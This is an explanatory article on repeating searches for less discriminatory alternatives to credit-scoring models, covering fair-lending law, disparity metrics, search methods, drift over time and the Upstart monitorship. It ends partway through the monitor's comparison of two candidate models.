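# Repeating the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives as Models and Data Change

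## What is a less discriminatory alternative, and how do firms look for one?

American lenders, employers and landlords use statistical models to decide whom to approve. A model learns from past records, such as which borrowers repaid, and scores each new applicant. Even when the model does not use race or sex, approval rates differ between groups, because income, length of credit history and many other predictors of repayment differ between them. A neutral practice has a *disparate impact* if it disadvantages a legally protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic.

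Disparate impact alone does not break the law. A bank has good reason to avoid borrowers who will default, and a model that predicts default helps it do so. It is harder to tell whether another model would work about as well with a smaller gap between the groups. Such a model is called a *less discriminatory alternative*, or LDA. To look for one, a firm trains variants (*candidate models*) of the model it uses or is about to use (the *baseline model*) and compares each with the baseline on accuracy and on the gap.

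### The three steps of a case

Courts analyze a disparate impact claim in three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group. The defendant then justifies the practice by a business need. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less disparate impact.

For employment, Congress wrote these burdens into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The complaining party must first demonstrate that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Finally, the complaining party can demonstrate an alternative, but it wins on that basis only if the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative. The statute defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of production and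 persuasion, which means presenting evidence and convincing the court.

Housing and credit cases follow the same order but use a different test of justification. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) gives the test as a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest under the Fair Housing Act and a "legitimate business need" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Both are now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its credit rules in April 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), and civil rights groups have sued over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The housing department has proposed to withdraw its own rules (HUD, 2026).

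The law is less settled than the three steps suggest on whether plaintiffs must prove that an alternative exists or defendants must prove that none does. In 1971 a federal appeals court, in *Robinson v. Lorillard*, required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial impact. Four years later the Supreme Court, in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody*, described alternatives as something for the plaintiff to show, without disapproving the earlier rule. In 1991 Congress restored the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court ruling made plaintiffs' task harder, and this brought back the ambiguity about who bears the burden. In 2006 an appeals court still treated the lack of other workable measures as part of what the employer had to prove. In housing, HUD put the burden on plaintiffs in 2013, reasoning that neither side should have to prove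 a negative.

Black and colleagues want the defendant's justification to include proof that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before putting the model into use. They concede that no court has addressed such a duty. Their practical case is good, since the firm holds the data, code and computing power, while a rejected applicant has almost nothing to search with. To the worry that firms would have to prove a negative, they answer that a firm would need to show only reasonable effort, not that no better model exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, observe that lending cases rarely reach the alternatives step and that regulators usually settle before anyone argues about it. So there is very little case law on what a proper search looks like, and firms have mostly worked out their own methods.

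### Measuring the gap

For yes-or-no decisions the usual measure is the *adverse impact ratio*, or AIR:

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{approval rate of the protected group}}{\text{approval rate of the comparison group}}$$

An AIR of 1 means equal rates, and lower values mean a larger disadvantage. Interest rates and credit limits are amounts rather than approvals, and for these analysts use the *standardized mean difference*, or SMD:

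$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{protected group's average} - \text{comparison group's average}}{\text{standard deviation across everyone}}$$

If Black borrowers pay 20% interest on average, white borrowers pay 18.5%, and rates across all borrowers have a standard deviation of 6 points, the SMD is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25.

A gap is *statistically significant* when chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The common test for approval rates divides the gap by its standard error, and a result above about two counts as significant. Suppose a lender approves 40% of Black and 50% of white applicants. With 50 applicants in each group, the result is about 1.0, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 1,000 in each group, the result is about 4.5, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation. In very large samples, even a tiny gap can be significant. If a lender with 200,000 applicants in each group approves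 49.5% of one and 50% of the other, the result is about 3.2. That gap is almost certainly real, but the AIR is 0.99 and few people would think it justified rebuilding a model.

Analysts therefore also consider *practical significance*, meaning whether a gap is large enough to matter. The fullest public account of how they do this in lending is Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). Two advocacy groups and Upstart, an online lending platform, appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, to examine Upstart's model. The firm treated a gap as practically significant when the AIR fell below 0.90 or the SMD rose above 0.30, thresholds that in its experience many lenders share. The AIR threshold is stricter than the 0.80 used in employment under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb. Relman Colfax justified the difference on the grounds that an analyst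 can easily rebuild an automated model and measure what changes, which is seldom possible with an interview or a written test. Courts are split on whether a plaintiff must show practical significance.

Relman Colfax also measured the raw gaps, without adjusting for creditworthiness. Adjusting for credit score, for example, would mean assuming that the lender has to use that score, which is what the search is meant to test. Because that question is still open, a raw gap does not prove a violation, but it does give the firm a reason to look for alternatives.

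All these measures require knowing who belongs to which group, and outside mortgage lending creditors usually do not. They estimate race with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG. The method starts from how people with a given surname divide among racial groups, then updates those shares by where the applicant lives:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

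The result is a set of probabilities. In the proportional version that Relman Colfax used, an applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a person in each group. Other analysts assign a person to a group only if the probability is above a cutoff such as 80%, which leaves many people out. Relman Colfax did not test for gaps affecting American Indian or multiracial applicants, because BISG estimates for them are too unreliable.

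### Why another model usually exists

Many models can be about equally accurate and still differ in whom they approve, which is known as *model multiplicity*. Black and colleagues argue that, because of this, making a real model fairer doesn't have to reduce its accuracy, contrary to the common assumption that a prediction problem has one best answer. With ten applicants, ten different models could each be wrong about a different person and all have the same 10% error rate. With a hundred applicants and ten errors, there are about 17 trillion possible error patterns. Some put most of the wrongful rejections on one group, and others spread them out. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to choose the pattern with the smallest gap between groups.

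Black and colleagues conclude from this that a model with a disparate impact "almost always" has a less discriminatory alternative. They define such an alternative as a model with a meaningfully smaller gap in selection rates and performance within a small margin, ε, of the baseline's. They leave the size of ε to context.

The counting argument proves somewhat less than that. It counts ways to be wrong about a fixed set of people, whereas a usable model has to produce its pattern of errors from the inputs it has, and then repeat that pattern on people it has never scored. Black and colleagues accept that a very accurate model leaves few errors to move around, and that nobody can say in advance which change will shrink the gap. They rely partly on experiments, including one by Coston and colleagues on a criminal risk score, which found models within 1% of the baseline's accuracy and with a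 racial gap in selection more than 10% smaller. As Gillis and colleagues point out, the method in that experiment produces a collection of models and draws one at random for each decision. No lender could use it, because a rejected borrower could apply again until the draw came out well.

### How firms search

The traditional method tests the input variables one at a time. An analyst drops a variable, retrains the model, records the accuracy and the AIR, and restores the variable before testing the next. A model with 30 inputs must be retrained 30 times. Sometimes the analyst replaces a variable instead of dropping it. Gillis and colleagues give the example of gross income, which understates what older applicants can afford because more of their income is tax-free. A measure that accounts for tax may predict repayment equally well and disadvantage them less.

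This works tolerably for simple models but badly when two variables carry much the same information, since removing either one changes little while the other remains. Machine-learning models add to the difficulty by combining inputs in ways no one specified, and Relman Colfax warned that variables harmless on their own may produce a disparity in combination.

The next method therefore searches over combinations of variables. Thirty variables have more than a billion possible subsets, far too many to train a model on each, so an algorithm picks the promising ones. For each of these, the analyst also retunes the *hyperparameters*, the settings fixed before training, such as how large a decision tree may grow. Without retuning, a candidate model might look less accurate only because its settings suited a different set of variables.

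To search for alternatives, Relman Colfax built a replica of Upstart's baseline model and tried many combinations of variables. For each combination, it tuned and retrained the model, then measured both disparity and performance. A promising candidate was then retrained in Upstart's own systems to check the replica's results. Its risk predictions also had to be run through Upstart's pricing and approval software, because a smaller gap in predicted default helps applicants only if it leads to a smaller gap in interest rates or approvals.

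Firms can vary more than a model's variables and settings. Black and colleagues suggest also varying the definition of default, for example 12, 16 or 20 weeks without payment. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing types of model before tuning any one of them. This "horizontal" search suits firms without the resources for a long "vertical" one.

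*Adversarial debiasing* goes further and changes the training itself. Two models train against each other. The predictor estimates who will default. The adversary receives the predictor's scores and tries to guess each applicant's race from them. At every step the adversary adjusts to guess better, while the predictor adjusts to forecast default well and make the adversary guess badly. In its simplest form the predictor minimizes

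$$L_{\text{default}} - \lambda \, L_{\text{adversary}}$$

where each *L* is a model's prediction error and λ sets how much weight the adversary's failure gets. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the scores reveal less about race, usually at some cost in accuracy, and a firm that repeats the training at many values of λ gets a whole range of candidates to choose from. Once training ends the firm discards the adversary, and scoring a new applicant requires no information about race.

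Training did use that information, though, which is the main legal worry about the method. Scholars disagree on when such use amounts to disparate treatment. Black and colleagues prefer searches over variables and settings, partly because the analyst then uses race only to test finished models, which they think should not raise this concern. Correcting scores afterwards is riskier still. Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or to set different cutoffs, by race or sex.

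Methods that alter training can still produce sizeable gains. Samad and colleagues report that a related technique, distribution matching, cut racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20% with no loss of accuracy.

None of these methods can show that no alternative exists, because a search that finds nothing may have missed one. Gillis and colleagues built a method that can show this for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. It considers every linear model with no more false positives and no more false negatives than the baseline. It then returns the one with the smallest gap between groups, or certifies that none has a smaller gap than the baseline. The certificate covers only linear models and only the population in the data, so a lender with a more complex model gets a partial answer.

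### A worked example

Suppose a lender has finished one search, or *round*, and has one candidate worth discussing. The test data contain 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants.

| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 40% | 46% |
| White applicants approved | 50% | 50% |
| AIR | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Correct predictions of repayment | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Shortfall in approvals of Black applicants | 100 | 40 |

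The shortfall is the number of additional Black applicants the lender would approve if it approved them at the same rate as white applicants. The candidate cuts the shortfall by more than half without reducing the total number of white applicants approved, and it raises the AIR from well below 0.90 to just above it. It also makes four more mistakes per thousand applicants.

Whether those four mistakes rule out the candidate depends on the firm's *performance tolerance*, the loss of accuracy it will accept in an alternative. Neither courts nor agencies have set a figure. Relman Colfax, which had not yet set a tolerance for Upstart, described lenders that reject a candidate once a standard accuracy measure drops by 5%. Some of them take this limit from their own rules for maintaining models, reasoning that if a 5% drop on later data would not make them rebuild a model, the same drop is a poor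 reason to reject a fairer one. The candidate easily meets that standard.

A model that makes more errors in total than the baseline fails the test that Gillis and colleagues use. They count a model as an alternative only if it rejects no larger a share of good borrowers than the baseline and approves no larger a share of bad ones. Overall error is a weighted average of those two rates, so a model with more total errors must be worse on at least one of them. Overall accuracy doesn't show which rate is worse, so the lender should check both. Extra defaults cost it the money it lent, while extra rejections of people who would have repaid cost it only the interest.

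The 0.92 also needs checking. With 1,000 applicants in each group, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 0.84 to 1.01, so the true figure may still be below 0.90. About 20,000 applicants in each group would narrow the range to 0.90–0.94.

Relman Colfax would not recommend a candidate that pushed another group's AIR below 0.90, however much Black applicants gained, or one that caused a statistically significant drop in the AIR of a group already below 0.90. It would accept a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 for women. The practical threshold is useful because a rule against any drop would exclude candidates that help one group a great deal and barely hurt another. The candidate must also predict risk about as accurately for each group as before and meet the stability standards the lender applies to its ordinary models.

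If several candidates remain, the lender still has to choose among them. Relman Colfax suggested choosing the one with the largest total reduction in shortfall across the affected groups. This rule favors large groups over small ones, and a lender whose candidates help different groups would have to decide whether to accept that.

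## Why can the result of one search stop being true?

Suppose the lender adopts the candidate from the worked example, which has an AIR of 0.92. That figure was measured for one trained model, applied at one cutoff to one set of applicants. In normal operation, the lender retrains the model on new records, tightens or loosens the cutoff, and attracts different customers, any of which can change the AIR. A search that finds no acceptable alternative can also become outdated, because the lender may later get data or methods that would produce one.

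### Retraining picks a different model

Training a model involves chance. The software may set aside a random part of the records for testing, or process the rest in random order, and each random choice yields a slightly different model. Because so many models are about equally accurate, a retrained model can be as accurate as the old one and still approve different people.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, which develops a rule for when to end a search. Their mortgage data came from 2017 federal records for New York, and the models predicted whether an application ended in a loan. They drew 45 samples of 3,000 records, trained 5,000 models of each type on random parts of each sample, and measured every model on the full data. The gap in the table is the selection rate of white applicants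 minus that of all other applicants.

| Type of model | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (adds up weighted inputs) | 30.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 19.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects earlier errors) | 19.4 points | 1.3 points |

If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the gaps of two random forests chosen at random would differ by about 6 points on average, and those of two boosted-tree models by about 1.5. Accuracy varied much less, with the most and least accurate models less than five percentage points apart for nearly every combination of dataset and model type.

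The random-forest figure probably overstates the problem for a real lender. Each forest had only ten trees, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the hundreds of thousands or millions of records that credit models often use. For a large lender using boosted trees, randomness in retraining may barely change the gap. Switching from logistic regression to either kind of tree model changed the gap by more than ten points.

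Chance matters more if the lender chose a model whose gap was small by luck. Suppose it trains a hundred random forests with an average gap of 19 points and keeps one with a gap of 9, two standard deviations below the average. At the next routine retraining, the expected gap is 19 points again, because nothing in the training process keeps it small. A lender that instead narrowed the gap by dropping a variable or changing a hyperparameter can make the same choice in the next version, and more of the improvement should last.

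### The cutoff moves

A credit model produces scores, and the lender decides how high a score must be for approval. Lenders tend to raise the cutoff when they expect more defaults and to lower it when they want to grow. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the average is 0 in the comparison group and −0.3 in the protected group. At a cutoff of *c*,

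$$\text{AIR}(c) = \frac{1-\Phi(c+0.3)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

| Cutoff | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | AIR | AIR of a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 76% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 21% | 0.69 | 0.62 |

At a cutoff of −1, the AIR is 0.901, just above the acceptable minimum of 0.90. When the lender raises the cutoff to 0 or 0.5, the disparity becomes practically significant, although the model has not changed. The higher cutoff excludes applicants who scored just above the old one. They make up a larger share of the approved applicants in the lower-scoring group, so that group loses proportionally more approvals.

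As the cutoff rises from 0 to 0.5, the AIR keeps falling, but the difference between the two approval rates shrinks from 12 points to 10. A lender that tracked only the difference would think matters had improved.

A new cutoff can also reverse the ranking of two models. The candidate in the last column leaves the comparison group's scores unchanged. It raises the protected group's average to −0.2 but narrows the spread of that group's scores to a standard deviation of 0.8. The candidate is less discriminatory than the baseline at cutoffs of −1 and 0, but more discriminatory at 0.5, because fewer of the protected group's scores reach that high. A lender that adopted the candidate while approving half the comparison group, then raised its cutoff to 0.5, would be using the more discriminatory model.

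One model can have several adverse impact ratios (AIRs) even on the same day. Upstart's bank and investment partners used the same model but had different approval rules, prices and applicants. Relman Colfax described these differences as an inherent limit on its analysis.

### The applicants change

The people who apply can change even if the model and the cutoff stay fixed. A lender might advertise somewhere new, or a recession might hurt one group more than another. The term *drift* covers changes in who applies and in how applicants' data relate to repayment.

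*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyzes one simple kind of drift. The share of people with a given outcome changes in one group, while the people with each outcome look the same as before. For a lender, this means that fewer members of a group would repay, but those who would repay still resemble earlier good borrowers. The paper proves that some fairness measures then stay constant for a fixed model and others can drift. A group's approval rate shows why:

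$$\text{approval rate} = \pi a + (1-\pi)b$$

Here π is the share of the group that would repay, *a* is the approval rate among those who would repay, and *b* is the approval rate among those who would default. This kind of drift changes π but not *a* or *b*.

Suppose a model approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. If 90% of the comparison group and 80% of the protected group would repay, the approval rates are 75% and 70%, and the AIR is 0.93. Then a large local employer closes, and the share of the protected group who would repay falls to 65%. The group's approval rate drops to 62.5%, and the AIR drops to 0.83. The model's error rates are still identical for the two groups, so a lender that monitored only those rates would see no change.

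Lending can also cause drift. *FairSense* (2025) describes a loop in which a model approves people partly on their credit scores, borrowers who default lose points, and their lower scores make them more likely to be rejected next time. If one group defaults more often, its scores fall over time. A model that passed a fairness test at launch may then fail it. How fast this happens depends partly on the approval cutoff and on how many points borrowers lose when they default.

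Drift can also change how the models compare on accuracy. Relman Colfax trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on about four years of Upstart loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from 2014 to 2018, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of five subsets. A lender that rejected the alternative because of its weaker result on the older loans would have gained almost no accuracy on the newer ones.

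The experiment may make the alternative look better than it is, because the analysts chose which variables to drop using loan records up to early 2021, which included information from the test period. They also used a simpler model than Upstart's own. The experiment still gives a lender reason to check a rejected candidate on *out-of-time data*, from a later period than the training data, before treating the rejection as final.

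### New data, methods and needs

Gillis and colleagues can certify that no linear model does better than a given baseline, but only for the inputs the lender already has. New inputs allow models that earlier searches could not have found. The research organization FinRegLab (2025) tested one such input, the record of money moving in and out of an applicant's bank account. It joined these records to credit bureau files, built several models with and without them, and compared the predictions with actual outcomes on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

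FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* reports that the machine-learning model using both bureau data and bank account records predicted best, overall and for every subgroup. The model also had the highest approval rates for most subgroups at most risk thresholds, while approving relatively few people who went on to default. Higher approval rates for most groups don't guarantee a smaller gap between them. If approvals rise from 40% to 44% in one group and from 50% to 55% in another, the AIR stays at 0.80. But a lender that searched using only bureau data and found no less discriminatory alternative would have good reason to search again once it had bank account records.

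The result of a search can also stop being true when new search methods become available. A lender that once tested variables one at a time may find a less discriminatory alternative when it searches over combinations of variables or tries adversarial debiasing.

The business need can also change, and an alternative has to meet the lender's current need. Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment and combines them into an estimate of cash flow. Relman Colfax searched for smaller disparities only in predicted default, and suggested that a later search might cover both. If a lender starts to consider early repayment, an alternative chosen for predicting default may no longer perform well enough. If the lender later stops considering it, alternatives it once rejected may become acceptable.

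The result of a search can also change when mistakes become more expensive. The candidate in the worked example made four more mistakes per thousand applicants. A lender might accept that on loans of $2,000 but refuse it on loans of $20,000, where each extra default can cost ten times as much.

### Lenders see repayment only for loans they made

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem (a label is the outcome a model learns to predict). Relman Colfax pointed out that Upstart's training data covered only people whom Upstart had approved and who had then accepted the loan. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes training and testing models only on such loans as standard practice in research on fair credit scoring.

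Each model in use therefore shapes the data for the next one. Suppose an early model rejects everyone with less than two years of credit history, though most of them would have repaid. The next model's training data contain no such borrowers, so it can't learn from those data that most of them would repay. Approving them also can't improve a candidate model's measured accuracy, because the test data don't contain them either. Relman Colfax warned that past mistakes of this kind undermine both the baseline and the alternatives.

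This problem doesn't affect the AIR, since a lender can score everyone who applied, including those it rejected, and count the approvals. It does affect accuracy and any fairness measure that depends on repayment, such as the share of good borrowers rejected. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a bank that knows about repayment only among people it approved, and warns that fairness results for that group may not hold for all applicants, especially if the earlier approvals were biased. So a lender's search compares a fairly reliable estimate of disparity with a much less reliable estimate of performance.

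Adopting an alternative improves the data for the next search. The candidate model in the worked example approved 46% of Black applicants instead of 40%. For every thousand Black applicants, the lender would approve at least 60 whom the baseline would have rejected, and would see how they repay. If it keeps the baseline, it won't have this repayment data, and a search a year later will start with the same gap.

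Lenders have long used *reject inference* to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) included a form of it in a search for less discriminatory alternatives. They estimated outcomes for rejected applicants from the repayment of approved applicants with similar recorded characteristics. This extrapolation sometimes gave lower disparities than the common method of giving extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected ones.

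The method assumes that past approvals depended only on characteristics in the data. A loan officer who acted on an impression from an interview would break that assumption. A fully automated lender satisfies it but has approved nobody below its cutoff, so estimates for those people rest on a guess about how the pattern among approved applicants continues below the cutoff.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness over repeated decisions. Its method estimates how much the predicted outcomes distort the measured disparity and adjusts for that distortion. In partly simulated tests, the method's results were close to those of a system given every true outcome. Lenders cannot run the same check on their own applicants because they do not know every true outcome.

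### How much disparities move in practice

Property tax provides unusually direct evidence of drift because assessed values stay fixed while the market moves. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assigns each home a value, taxes the owner on it, and normally keeps that value for three years. It had long assessed cheaper homes too high relative to their sale prices. Liu measured this pattern as the slope of the logarithm of the ratio of assessed value to sale price against the logarithm of sale price. A slope of zero means equal treatment. A slope of −0.46 means that a home that sells for 10% more has a ratio about 4% lower.

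In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county reassessed any homes there. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. This drift narrowed the disparity by making the old assessed values of cheap homes less excessive.

The county then introduced a machine-learning model with richer data, one region at a time. In Chicago in 2021, the model removed about half of the slope, though this estimate was borderline statistically significant in Liu's preferred test. In the southern suburbs in 2023, the slope changed by only −0.01, with a standard error of 0.03. Market changes had already corrected part of the problem there. Prices also stalled that year in the neighborhoods where they had risen fastest, which left the new values in those neighborhoods too high. An evaluator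 who saw only one of these regions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Liu argues that fairness audits should be timed to changes in the market instead of a fixed schedule. However, the drift in the southern suburbs was in the gap between cheap and expensive homes, and it does not show how fast racial gaps in lending change.

The longest record comes from hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues followed 1.74 million surgical cases at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter for the next ten years. They left one set of models unchanged and updated the other, without considering race or sex, whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the actual ones.

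The gap in accuracy between men and women widened in all three original models. Updating the models returned it almost to its starting size for readmission, partly reversed the growth for death, and made no difference for pneumonia. Accuracy in predicting pneumonia also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and updating did not close that gap. But the racial gap in accuracy for readmission stayed stable even as the model's overall accuracy declined. Racial gaps in how well predicted risks matched actual ones were also generally stable, with or without updates.

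These updates adjusted the predicted risks without changing the underlying models. The simpler adjustments don't change how patients rank by risk, so with a fixed threshold they have much the same effect as moving the threshold on the original predictions. A lender that retrains from scratch changes more than Davis and colleagues did, so their results probably understate the effects its updates could have.

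There is less evidence on credit models. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested them across several years, with simulated recession conditions in 2020 and 2021. The racial gap in approval rates stayed between about 1 and 3 percentage points. A gap of 3 points keeps the AIR above 0.90 if the lender approves more than 30% of the comparison group, so drift of that size would not push most lenders below 0.90.

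Upstart's real figures were also fairly stable. Relman Colfax found an AIR below 0.90 for Black applicants in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The ratio for Hispanic applicants went from favorable in early 2021 to unfavorable a year later, but it stayed above 0.90. Repeating the measurement during that year would not have changed which group most needed a less discriminatory alternative.

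Where disparities stay this stable, a lender has little reason to repeat a full search every few months just because time has passed. It can measure its AIR much more often than it searches, since that takes only approval decisions and estimates of group membership. But a better model could become available even while the AIR holds steady. None of these studies repeated a search to see whether the best alternative had changed, so they give better evidence of how long a disparity lasts than of how long a search result stays true.

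Measuring too often can mislead, because small samples can make a disparity seem to change when it has not. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) compared updated models with the frozen originals on the same new data. Auditors usually report the size of a gap and ignore its direction, so chance differences in either direction count as a gap. This inflates small gaps more than large ones. In one of their examples, an update creates a 5-point gap where the original model had none, but with 500 people in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger, the measured increase averages only about 3 points.

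They also ran 2,000 simulated audits, each with 1,250 observations in each of ten periods, to see whether updating had changed a gap by more than half a point. With one standard method of calculating the margin of error, 1,919 audits were inconclusive, 78 were right and 3 were wrong. Another standard method, applied to the same data, gave 376 right answers and 43 wrong ones, including 13 findings that updating had reduced the gap.

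The way auditors count people can also reverse the result. In census employment data from 29 states, Ceross and Zhu found that updating narrowed the gap in false positives between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record counted for the number of people it represented. A lender could get a similar reversal without changing its model if, between two rounds, it changed how it turns BISG probabilities into groups.

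How often a lender can usefully measure the AIR therefore depends on the lender's size. In the worked example, it took about 20,000 applicants in each group to narrow the estimate to between 0.90 and 0.94. A lender that receives 1,000 applications a month from each group would need 20 months to collect that many. If it acted on every monthly figure, it would often be reacting to noise.

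## What happened when Upstart replaced its model before the search was finished?

Relman Colfax spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a less discriminatory version of Upstart's lending model. It found one that it would probably have recommended, but by then Upstart had replaced the original model. Relman Colfax's four public reports are the most detailed record of a search on a working credit model. They also describe a dispute about accuracy that would have arisen even if Upstart had kept the same model.

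### How the monitorship began

Upstart scores and prices personal loans for banks and investors, using data on applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that using education data could penalize people who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed the findings, and its co-founder Paul Gu wrote in *Upstart’s Commitment to Fair Lending* that quarterly tests on millions of applicants had consistently found that such data reduced bias. Democratic senators wrote to Upstart and other lenders, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund joined the Center in pressing the company for information.

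Upstart changed its use of education data before any monitoring began. It began grouping colleges by graduates' incomes instead of average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above average overall. Relman Colfax tested only the model with these changes, so nobody outside Upstart knows how much the changes helped.

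The three parties agreed to the monitorship on December 1, 2020, on terms set out in the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020). Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the work, whatever the monitor found. The monitor would report every four months for two years, and Upstart would have a commercially reasonable time to adopt any alternative the monitor recommended. In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart over discrimination on its platform unless it refused a recommendation and did not fix the problem within 30 days of notice. The agreement kept specific test results out of the public reports, so Upstart's exact AIRs remain unknown.

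An alternative had to "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but the parties did not define how much accuracy it could lose. They also did not require Upstart to keep its model unchanged while the monitor worked.

### What the monitor measured

Relman Colfax worked with Sentrana, a machine-learning firm, and the statistician Bernard Siskin. Their search for less discriminatory alternatives addressed disparate impact. They separately checked whether any single input served as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, which could amount to disparate treatment. They found no evidence that any did, but could not test the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally.

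Upstart's model predicts each applicant's risk of default and of early repayment. A pricing program turns those predictions into an interest rate, and an approval program then rejects anyone whose rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. A gap in predicted risk can therefore appear as a gap in prices or in approvals, depending on the lender. A bank with a low maximum rate rejects more high-risk applicants, while one with a high maximum approves them and charges them more.

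For the first quarter of 2021, Relman Colfax calculated approvals using the rules of one large partner bank, which had the most permissive maximum rate. So that the results would reflect Upstart's model, it assumed the same loan amount and term for every applicant and left out people who failed every bank's own entry requirements. Even at this lenient bank, the AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90. By Relman Colfax's reasoning, the AIR might have been lower at a stricter bank.

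Relman Colfax repeated the analysis for the third quarter of 2021 and found that the AIR was still below 0.90, as it was in Upstart's own figures for the first quarter of 2022. The gap in predicted default risk had been below the monitor's SMD threshold of 0.30 in the first quarter of 2021, but the gap in the model's risk scores was above it in the third quarter. Price gaps stayed below the threshold throughout.

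### What counted as an acceptable alternative

The monitor searched over combinations of variables and model settings, and set conditions for recommending any model it found. The conditions described earlier covered harm to other groups, accuracy for each group and stability.

The reduction in disparity also had to be statistically significant. Relman Colfax tested this by *bootstrapping*, or redrawing the sample many times to see how much a result varies by chance. But the reduction did not have to be large. The monitor used practical significance to decide whether to start a search, and knew of no court or agency that had used it to reject an improvement the search produced.

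Finally, the alternative could not perform "meaningfully worse" than the baseline. To define this, the monitor started from Upstart's method for testing its own models. Upstart divides its loan records into equal parts, or *folds*. It trains the model on all but one fold, measures the error on the fold it held out, and repeats this until it has held out each fold once. The model's error score is the average of these errors.

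The error varies from fold to fold, so the average is itself uncertain. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the errors across folds and *k* is the number of folds. With five folds, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart tested the model on another similar set of data, the average would have a 68% chance of landing within 10 points of the original and a 95% chance of landing within 20. Relman Colfax called such a range an *Uncertainty Interval*.

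The monitor, Relman Colfax, would accept an alternative if its average error was no more than 10 points above the baseline's. Upstart had chosen to use the baseline knowing that its performance might vary this much, so the monitor thought it would be hard to argue that a model within the same range failed to meet the same business need. Under the CFPB's official commentary at the time, the test was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. The monitor also cited employment cases in which courts had let employers treat test scores within a narrow band as equal, because small differences might reflect only measurement error. It chose the 68% range over the 95% range because an alternative near the edge of the wider range would be more likely to perform worse than the baseline in practice.

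The width of the interval depends on how the lender tests. Upstart said it used at least 15 folds when comparing models, which would reduce the interval to about 5 points. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow because Upstart got the extra folds by dividing the same records again, so the results were not independent. The monitor therefore did not prescribe a fixed number for later searches.

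### The alternative that the monitor found

Most of the candidates either had errors outside even the 95% interval or did not raise the AIR enough to be useful. Relman Colfax concentrated on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. It used 100,000 applicants from the first quarter of 2021 to estimate the models' effect on disparities, and 567,000 from the same quarter to estimate their effect on profits.

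| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 points | −1.27 points |

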